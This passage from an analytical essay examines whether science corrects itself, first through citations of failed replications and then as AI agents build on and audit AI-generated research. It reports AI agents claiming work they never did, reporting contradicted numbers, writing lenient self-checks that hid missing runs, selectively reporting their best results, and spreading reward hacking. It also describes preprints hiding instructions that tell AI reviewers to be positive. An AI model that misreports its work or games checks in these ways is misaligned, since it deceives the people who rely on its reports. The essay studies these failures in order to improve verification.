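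Few papers cite the replications partly because of how psychologists published them. The 2015 project reported 100 replications in a single article that did not cite the original studies, so someone looking up an original could easily miss its replication. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods*, von Hippel adds that search engines favour heavily cited papers, which puts new replications below the originals. He wants journals to require authors to cite replications alongside the originals.

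In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) avoided some of these problems by choosing four prominent cases. Each replication had at least 23 times as many participants as the original study. The researchers read the papers that cited the originals and judged whether each citation was favourable.

Baumeister's paper received 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019. Favourable citations made up 79% of the total before the replication and 77% afterwards, and only 18% of the papers citing it in 2019 also cited the replication. Citation patterns changed more for a 1988 study reporting that people find cartoons funnier when a pen held in the mouth makes them smile. Its annual citations fell from 56 to 41, and the share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

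Researchers can reasonably keep citing the original study, because the replication may have been flawed. The ego-depletion replication, for example, used a computer-based version of the task. But Hardwicke and colleagues looked at 60 papers that cited both studies and still favoured the original, and only 31 gave any argument for doing so. Most of these arguments were that the replication had used a different method or that some unknown condition had affected the result.

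### Whether citations show what scientists believe

Citations respond slowly, because a paper published this year may rest on work its authors planned several years ago. *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019), a post on Replication Index, raises this point about the psychologist John Bargh, whose citations kept rising after 2012 despite public doubts about research like his. Hardwicke and colleagues followed their cases for only three to five years after the replications, which may be too short to show the full effect. The 2023 study supports this concern, since it found that the drop in citations grew over time. Even so, with an average fall of 14%, a paper that would have had 100 citations still gets 86.

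Citations may also be a poor measure of belief, because researchers persuaded by a failed replication may leave the topic, so that only believers remain to cite the original. This probably happens, but if many people had left and nobody had replaced them, citations to Baumeister's paper should have fallen. Hardwicke and colleagues also mention an experiment in which psychologists modestly changed their beliefs after reading about replication results, which suggests that part of the problem is that researchers don't hear about these results.

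The problem extends beyond psychology. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science* describes a 2007 study of claims, including one that vitamin E protects the heart. After clinical trials contradicted the claims, citations to the original studies fell very slowly, and many authors still cited those studies with approval.

Dedicated replication largely solves the problems of coverage, sensitivity and attribution for the claims it targets. If it raises each of these, and publicity, from 80% to 95%, and 80% of researchers then stop relying on a false claim, the share of reliance that is corrected rises from 33% to 65% (0.95⁴ × 0.8). If only 20% stop, the share is 16%.

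A laboratory that has wasted a year trying to build on a false finding will readily drop it, but other laboratories may never hear about the failure. A published replication is available to everyone, yet most researchers who still cite the original finding do not mention the replication.

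## AI systems that build on AI-generated findings

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Those two manuscripts had therefore built on an AI-made mistake without exposing it.

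AI systems could make the argument from use much stronger. They can build on findings that no human has time to read, which would raise coverage, and do so within hours, which would speed up correction. But if an AI system makes the same mistakes as the one whose finding it uses, the two will agree, just as Chang's later protein structures agreed with his first.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000. With so many attempts, even a rare kind of mistake can account for a noticeable share of the apparent successes. Suppose the model solved 336 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,664. About 37 of its 373 results, or one in ten, would then be wrong.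 The real share may be much lower, but *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's notes caution that results without a computer-checkable proof may contain errors.

It is unclear who found the sign error, or how. None of the three manuscripts came with proof code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI may have noticed the error while trying to write such code. New research that used the results probably didn't reveal it, because the manuscripts had been public for less than a day. Most likely a person or an AI system found it by reading the argument closely.

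OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, for example by repairing proofs and stating more clearly which results they depended on. Within a day it had changed or withdrawn 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%. Journals almost never act so fast, and they rarely withdraw the papers that depend on a retracted one. OpenAI could do both because it controlled all the manuscripts and knew how they were connected. A mathematician elsewhere who had already used the faulty construction would still have had to hear about the withdrawal to correct their own work.

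Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. Five weeks later, Xena still counted only three withdrawals. Perhaps few serious errors remain, or perhaps few people have read the manuscripts closely. Some mathematicians may not want to read them. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), published by the Chinese finance portal 金融界, reports that a group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI, and that the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared the group's statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomes scrutiny and withdraws papers it cannot repair. However, it can only respond to errors that somebody finds.

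### What the proof code guarantees

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, the language that Axiom used for the classification of finite simple groups. Lean's core program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. This is a much stricter test than human reading, but it applies to the theorem written in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. The Xena post and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describe several things that a reader still has to check:

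1. The statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper.
2. The code compiles. This can be difficult for large proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory before Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. The proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms. An extra axiom is an assumption that nobody has proved.
4. The proof does not use the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

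The first check is easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The blog gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. The blogger has no reason to expect the other checks to fail, but notes that nobody has done them systematically yet.

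A later proof in Lean can import the corollary but not the full conjecture, because no code exists for the conjecture. An AI system that reads only the paper can rely on the full conjecture without noticing that the code is missing.

Building on a definition in Lean can also test it. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. If one of the groups on the list had the wrong definition, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would fail.

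In December 2026 OpenAI posted six manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They claim that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. The manuscripts also claim that there are infinitely many. Research that relies on the existence of one such space therefore has stronger support than research that requires infinitely many.

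For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model found the arguments and translated them into Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs independently, because it does not rely on the model's reasoning. But if the model misinterpreted a problem, it could make the same mistake in the paper and the code, and the kernel would not detect it.

### Nine agents write follow-up papers

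Most sciences have nothing like Lean's kernel. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents build on published research in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and set out what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15. They had the original papers, code and data, internet access, and no time limit.

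None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, which tested, for example, whether the reported numbers matched the agent's own records.

| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Included everything required | Met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
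| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent had never done. Failing a single item was enough to fail the whole check. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 never passed, while Opus 5.5 passed four times.

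False claims of completed work weaken downstream use as a test. With a routine technique that fails 10% of the time on a true finding and 90% of the time on a false one, an honest report of success raises belief in the finding from 50% to 90%. Suppose that half of all agents report success whatever happens. A reported success is then 95% likely if the finding is true and 55% likely if it is false, so belief rises only to

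0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%.

Reports of failure would be as informative as before, but there would be half as many of them.

Agents also struggled with a step that might have exposed errors in the original papers. Many tasks required them to reproduce a baseline before trying to improve on it, much as the scientists Peterson and Panofsky interviewed repeat part of a study to use it. At least 69 submissions, more than half, did not meet these requirements. Since scientists considered the original papers worth building on, the agents' own mistakes probably caused most of these failures. If an agent fails this often with sound material, its failure to reproduce a doubtful finding is weak evidence against that finding.

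*Into the Unknown* gives little evidence on whether agents question the work they build on, because its criteria concern the quality of the follow-up. About half the tasks did require agents to explore or test something rather than improve a method. One was to find where a theory of laser beams in plasma stops matching simulation results. But the scientist had suggested looking for a weakness there, so success would not show that an agent can find one unprompted.

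GPT-6 Astra also served as the judge, so it graded its own submissions. Lee and colleagues had it grade each submission four times and took the majority verdict. In a separate comparison, its verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a follow-up had met its goal. This supports the scientific grades more than the integrity check, because the scientists were not asked to trace numbers through the agents' files.

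In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many on integrity as the original judge had, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order. If it also passed twice as many of all 135, about 93 would still fail. The conclusion that most submissions had integrity problems therefore probably doesn't depend on the judge, although the exact number does.

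### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A false claim in an agent's paper can come from a real result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues manually checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent might report an accuracy that it had computed for another model.

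Someone building on such a paper would find a misattributed number hard to notice, because it is realistic and appears in the files. A simple program that looks for a number anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text fits the number's source. Human reviewers confirmed 78 of the 85 claims that the stricter program certified.

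However, the stricter program certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. Rejecting every uncertified claim would therefore throw out more good claims than bad ones. An AI model with the same evidence accepted more of the good claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. The two methods work best together, with people checking the claims that remain doubtful.

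The comparison was possible only because the benchmark released the agents' complete files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey that found AI research systems seldom provide the intermediate records needed for such checks. Without these records, whoever builds on the work may discover a misattributed number only if a later experiment depends on it.

### When every builder misses the same error

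Large numbers of AI builders might seem to compensate for each one's weaknesses. How far they can depends on how much the builders' mistakes overlap. Suppose that a fraction *c* of errors is invisible to every builder, perhaps because all of them learned from the same data. Each use catches any other error with probability *s*. A single use then misses a visible error with probability 1 − *s*, and *n* independent uses all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. The share of all errors that *n* uses catch is

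(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*).

The table uses *s* = 0.5.

| Number of uses | Errors caught if builders share no blind spot (*c* = 0) | Errors caught if 30% are invisible to all (*c* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 88% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% |

After ten uses, almost all the remaining errors are in the shared blind spot, so the next ninety uses catch almost none of them. One use by an outsider with different blind spots can catch more than those ninety. If the outsider catches half of all errors, including half of those the others cannot see, the share of errors caught rises from 70% to 85%.

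A shared blind spot also makes a record of successful use weaker evidence that a finding is true. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of being false. If it is true, every use succeeds. If it is false, each use has a 50% chance of failing, provided the builders can detect the error. After ten successes, the chance that the finding is false is about 0.02% if the builders share no blind spot, but 7% if they share one that keeps them from detecting 30% of errors.

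Nobody knows the value of *c* for research, but models' mistakes on test questions clearly overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

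The result does not show that all models would miss the same 60% of research errors, because multiple-choice tests offer only a few ways to be wrong, some questions have faulty answer keys, and the models are now old. But it is a reason not to count ten models as ten independent checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Song, which found that using a different model as the reviewer can catch errors that the original model would miss. The reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence, so a weak but different model may catch less than a strong model checking work like its own.

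Even a single agent's checks can repeat its own errors. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program checked against the schedule instead of the original plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found such lenient checking in 58 of the 64 runs they examined in detail.

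Claude Opus 5 drafted the agents' instructions for each task, and scientists edited them. One draft stated that a paper had found larger prediction errors wherever a certain warning signal was larger. The scientist editing it corrected this, because the result applied only to models trained in a particular way. Without that edit, all nine agents would have started from the same misreading, and agreement among their follow-ups would have been no evidence that it was right. The scientists made 112 edits in total, though many of them clarified the task rather than corrected an error.

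### How errors could accumulate

When AI systems build on one another's results, an error can affect a long chain of later work. Suppose 5% of findings are false, and each finding in a chain of ten depends on the one before it. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If checks catch 99.9% of the errors before anyone builds on them, the chance rises to over 99.9%. If the checks catch only 70% because of a shared blind spot, the chance is 86%, so about one chain in seven contains a false finding. A later finding may still be true even if something it relied on is false, but the evidence for it will be weaker than it looks.

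*Dead Science Walking* points out that AI systems also take on errors from the human literature, including those caused by publication bias. In Nissen and colleagues' model of how claims become accepted as facts, only about 53% of accepted facts are true if journals publish 5% of negative results. An AI system that combines three such facts would have all three right only 15% of the time (0.53³). If journals publish 20% of negative results, the figure is 83%.

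Reading the whole literature does not solve this problem, because the literature leaves out unpublished results. Human scientists who rely on the literature miss them too, so adding people to the group building on the findings would not help unless they had unpublished results of their own or went looking for them.

Agents can also create a new version of the bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection was removed. If 20 runs differ only by random variation, the best one will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Another agent that tries to improve on this result will be comparing its work with an inflated score.

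Bad practices can spread between agents too. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

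### When agents report what went wrong

Agents sometimes report failures that a human laboratory might keep to itself. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to improve a method for simulating metals. Its version beat the old one on one test but did worse when fitted to the full data. It also did worse on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote its paper around these results.

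Lee and colleagues count this as a weakness because the agent stopped trying to reach the goal, and they saw similar behaviour in 34 of the 64 runs. They are right from the point of view of a scientist who wants a better method. But an honest report of a failed attempt helps science correct itself more than no report does, because other builders can learn from it. An agent can also write up a failure in very little time, which removes one of the main reasons that companies and laboratories do not publish their own.

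But GPT-5.6 Sol reported the limits of its own method, not an error in the paper it started from. The best evidence that agents can expose errors in their source material comes from Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, which revealed the false step in Walter's 1986 paper.

Axiom's agents had two advantages over the agents that wrote the follow-up papers. They had to work through the argument, so they could not take its conclusions as given. Lean also rejected any step that did not follow, however plausible it seemed to the agent. An agent studying plasma or metals has no software that will stop it from writing a convincing paper based on a false result.

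## Whether checking can keep pace with AI output

AI systems can produce findings far more cheaply than people can. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The coverage model gives a rough idea of what this could do to a literature. When each finding has two uses on average and projects choose at random, about 14% of findings go unused. If findings grow tenfold while the number of projects building on them stays the same, the average falls to 0.2 uses, and the unused share rises to

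exp(−0.2) ≈ 82%.

The share of findings used at least twice also falls, from 59% to under 2%. This matters because one failed attempt to use a finding is rarely enough to show that it is false.

### What more builders would restore

The 82% figure unrealistically assumes that AI systems produce findings but never build on them. If the number of projects that build on earlier findings also grows tenfold, the share of findings that go unused returns to 14%. If it grows only fivefold, that share is 37%. AI systems that build on findings also work fast and can write up a failure with very little effort, so they could find failures sooner and report more of them, as well as test more findings.

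They help less with sensitivity, attribution and uptake. Repeating a use that is unlikely to fail even if the finding is wrong does not make it a better test. Agents' own mistakes make it hard to tell whether the finding caused a failure, and anyone who later relies on the finding still has to look up whether it failed elsewhere.

Someone building an AI model can sometimes expose an error that generations of people missed. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes how Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, found that his AI's boiling-point predictions clashed with a 75-year-old database. He assumed his model was wrong, but when he traced the figures to the original literature, he found that the error was in the database. Further checks turned up an error in an authoritative measurement about a century old. Pios was using the data for another purpose, which is how defenders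 of the argument from use expect errors to be found, though these were found very late. A person also had to go back to the old papers to determine whether the model or the database was right.

That kind of attention does not increase with the number of agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a field to work on and told them to make progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. If each month of output took four months to review, the reviewers would be three years behind after the agents had run continuously for a year.

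They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it sounds, because most of them spent a quarter or less of that time on checking. Either the output needed little checking or these scientists checked it too little.

### Predicted crystals

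In materials science, laboratory work limits how quickly AI predictions can be checked. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals by altering known ones. It estimates their energy with a neural network, then tests the promising ones with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation. Amil Merchant and colleagues reported in *Nature* that GNoME had found 2.2 million structures. The calculations indicated that about 381,000 of these were stable, meaning they should not break down into other known materials. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

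In the same issue, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software compares the X-ray pattern of the product with the pattern expected from the predicted crystal. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Other chemists objected within days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had given each element its own position, which made known compounds look new. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to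 show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

GNoME drew criticism too. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) reviewed its list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A similar dispute followed in 2025 over Microsoft's MatterGen. Its developers had made one of the compounds it proposed, but Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that chemists had reported the same compound, in disordered form, in 1972.

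Specialists found all of these problems by reading the papers and the data, not because somebody needed a compound and could not make it. The A-Lab's software could not have found its own error, because it was searching for the ordered crystals that the predictions described.

Testing by use is far too slow to check all 381,000 stable crystals. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, a single laboratory would need about 306 years to attempt them all. A hundred such laboratories would need three years, and would learn only whether each compound can be made, not whether it works well in a battery. The count of 736 dates from 2023 and has presumably risen, but it would have to rise about 500-fold to cover the list.

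A defender of GNoME can reply that nobody needs to test the whole list, since a chemist looking for a battery material tries only a few promising candidates. That is reasonable as long as people treat the entries as suggestions and do not train other AI models on them.

One laboratory could also find out how far to trust the list by trying to make a random sample of its crystals. Attempting 1,000 would take about ten months and would estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share that can be made. This would be dedicated checking, and it would take no more work if the list were ten times longer.

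### Errors that AI finds by reading

Checking can keep up much more easily when the evidence is text. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly sampled papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. For papers at the NeurIPS conference, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

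To measure its precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure how much it missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60%. If both rates hold generally, the real number of mistakes per paper is about

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

This figure is rough because the 316 came from papers in which the checker had already flagged something serious, the judges had built the checker, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

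Most of the mistakes were also minor. A misnumbered equation, for example, doesn't make a paper's findings false. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of those 86 the same way.

People could feasibly check everything such a tool flags, including the false alarms. If all 3.5 million science and engineering articles published in a year had as many flags per article as these papers, there would be about 16 million flags. Judging them would take about 1,500 of the world's millions of researchers working full time if each flag took ten minutes, or about 9,000 if each took an hour. Getting journals to act on the confirmed errors would probably be harder.

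An agent can also compare a paper with its code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, did this for 100 randomly chosen papers. The agent could retrieve code for only 87, and in those it reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or methods that differed from their descriptions. Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of these reports and considered 1.7% incorrect and about another 8.3% trivial.

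This high precision came partly from a separate checking pass that tried to refute each report. Precision is little guide to how many discrepancies the agent overlooked. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that by comparing agents' reports with complaints that people had posted on GitHub, where most researchers share code. These complaints are one of the few public records of users' failures. For about 90% of papers, the best agent found a problem related to one that people had reported, without running any code.

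### Rerunning computations

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published a more demanding audit. It covered all 168 papers that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, chose for talks from 23,918 submissions. For each paper with usable code, SAI's agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the results with each claim in the paper.

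According to 程, 92 papers had at least five checkable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of them, and more than 80% in eight. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports the same 34 and eight, but out of 105 completed runs. With either total, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in fewer than four in ten papers.

These were among the most admired papers of the year. The result does not mean that most of their claims are false. Some code lacked a file or depended on software that had since changed. Four papers relied on commercial models that their owners had withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments. Some experiments needed more computing power than SAI had. The median paper scored 28–30%, or 42–50% when SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware.

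Suppose that 80% of the claims are true, and that agents reproduce 45% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. After a failed reproduction, a claim is still about 70% likely to be true:

(0.8 × 0.55) / (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.70.

After a successful audit, the claim is 97% likely to be true. This kind of audit is therefore better at confirming claims than at refuting them. Even a successful audit can miss errors, because rerunning the original code repeats any bugs in it.

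A specific contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than a failed run. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judge model that appeared nowhere in its code.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger, looser exercise from the same summer, a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so in each case either at least one team was wrong or the teams had tested different things. Many tests were small, and Hugging Face's instructions in *Reproducing ICML 2026* were for agents to label such runs as "toy" results.

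The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for such studies, accepted 16 papers this year (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). Those papers were reviewed and are surely more careful on average than the agents' checks. But agents examined more than a hundred times as many papers in under three weeks, which suggests that the number of attempts is no longer the main constraint in this field.

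Money can limit checking. SAI estimated that rerunning a typical paper in full would cost about $8,900 at cloud computing prices. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million, so the average is at least $36,000. But repeating a computation seldom costs much more than running it the first time, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the $15 that an AI-written paper can cost. A large number of $15 papers would be cheap to rerun, and most of the effort would go into deciding what the results mean.

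Missing code and data are becoming less of an obstacle to checking. In *The embrace of open science*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. In other fields, AI agents may have to work without the code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and methods descriptions from social science papers and had them write new analysis code. Some attempts failed because the agents made mistakes, and others because the paper had left out a step. Writing new code is harder than rerunning the original, but a success is stronger evidence because the agents are less likely to repeat a programming error.

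### Fooling a reviewer

Error rates measured on honest papers may not hold once authors know that an AI system will read their work. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with instructions hidden in white or tiny text that told AI reviewers to be positive. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, treats such weaknesses as a serious problem for journals that hope AI will reduce their reviewers' workload. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one AI reviewer, developed at Stanford, "cannot be trusted in isolation", and that reviewing a project's files as well as its paper reveals more failures.

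Authors can defeat a journal's checker without any tricks if they run the same checker before submitting and fix whatever it flags. The journal will then find almost nothing wrong, even though a checker that catches 60% of mistakes misses the other 40%. The paper is better than it was, but the journal can no longer learn much about the remaining mistakes from a clean report.

A complete record of the research is harder to fake. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) built a research system that saves every query, piece of code and result, and gave separate *audit agents* access to these logs. When they planted errors in the system's claims, an audit agent identified the errors with an F1 score of 96.5%. (F1 is a kind of average of precision and the share of errors found.) Scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work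 by hand.

The audit agents also caught a real error. The system had looked at test data while developing a model, which makes a model seem better than it is. Because the logs recorded when this happened, the team could return to an earlier point and redo only the affected work, which a laboratory that finds a flaw in a published paper can seldom do.

These results come from the people who built the system, and planted errors are probably more clear-cut than the mistakes agents make on their own. An audit agent also has nothing to read if the producer does not keep or share the logs.

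### Proofs, computations and experiments

How well checking keeps up depends mostly on what a check consists of.

| Kind of result | What a check takes | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with computer-checkable code | hours of computing | whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem |
| Computation with code and data | typically about $8,900 for a prominent ICML paper | bugs in the shared code, and whether the data suit the question |
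| Experiment | materials, animals or patients, and sometimes years | whether the measurement means what the experimenters think |

Mathematics is in the best position to keep pace with AI output. In September 2026 about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, a fifth as long. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the first two papers to build on the result assumed it without checking the proof. Without the Lean check, nobody could have learned from those papers whether the result was correct.

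Some scientists hope to bring this kind of checking to other fields. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), AI agents stated their assumptions about a problem, derived an answer, and proved in Lean that the answer followed from the assumptions. A scientist then approved or rejected the assumptions. All the final answers were correct in eight runs on four small problems, such as how fast a cup of coffee cools. The scientist had to read between 16 and 97 lines of each proof, usually about 30, while Lean checked up to 428.

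This saves labour, but Lean checks only the deduction. If the scientist approves the wrong law of heat loss, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong cooling time. The A-Lab's mistake was similar because it lay in an assumption about how atoms arrange themselves. Somebody still has to check such assumptions against the real world, and for a new drug or alloy that requires an experiment. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth field, and those proposals are still untested.

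### Who should pay for the checking

One proposal is to put more of the burden on those who produce papers. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out careless work, and that AI has removed this filter without making papers comparably easy to check. He does not expect better AI alone to solve the problem, because paper mills can keep using whatever gets past reviewers. One improvement in generation also yields many more papers, which checkers must handle one at a time.

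Ma wants authors to supply a *blueprint* with each paper, a map of which claims, evidence and assumptions support which. The author would do this once, so later readers wouldn't have to reconstruct it. Blueprints would also help with attribution, because someone whose project failed could see what the finding had rested on. But an AI system can invent a blueprint as easily as a tidy paper, so blueprints would do more to make honest work easier to check than to keep out dishonest work. The ICML challenge suggests that Ma is too pessimistic about checking many papers at once, at least where agents can rerun the work.

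In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) instead proposes that whoever runs a research agent earn credits by reviewing other work and use them to publish. If each paper needs three reviews, a producer of 1,000 papers has to supply 3,000, so the capacity to review grows with output. Törnberg concedes that this could encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews. He would also take reviewers from different operators and model families to limit shared errors.

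He also suggests that agents continuously replicate published work, and that each claim's current standing be shown separately from the fact of its publication. A correction would link to later work that depends on the claim. This would help corrections get noticed, because a reader would see the failed replication beside the original. *Position* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. The benefit of both proposals depends on people consulting the record before they build on a claim. Continuous replication is also practical only where a replication is a computation, so Törnberg's agents could not do it for a ten-year clinical trial.

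Another approach is to check the findings that others depend on first. If a tenth of findings attract half of all uses, checking that tenth covers half of all uses. When output grows tenfold, this takes only as many checks as there used to be findings. It is hard to know in advance which findings people will use, but those who build on a finding can avoid this problem by checking it just before they rely on it, as drug companies do when they validate a target. The number of checks then depends on how much people build, not on how much AI systems publish, and nobody checks the 82% of findings that go unused. Checking just before use doesn't cover reviewers and AI models that take in findings in bulk, so they would also need checks on random samples.

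### Verified results that nobody understands

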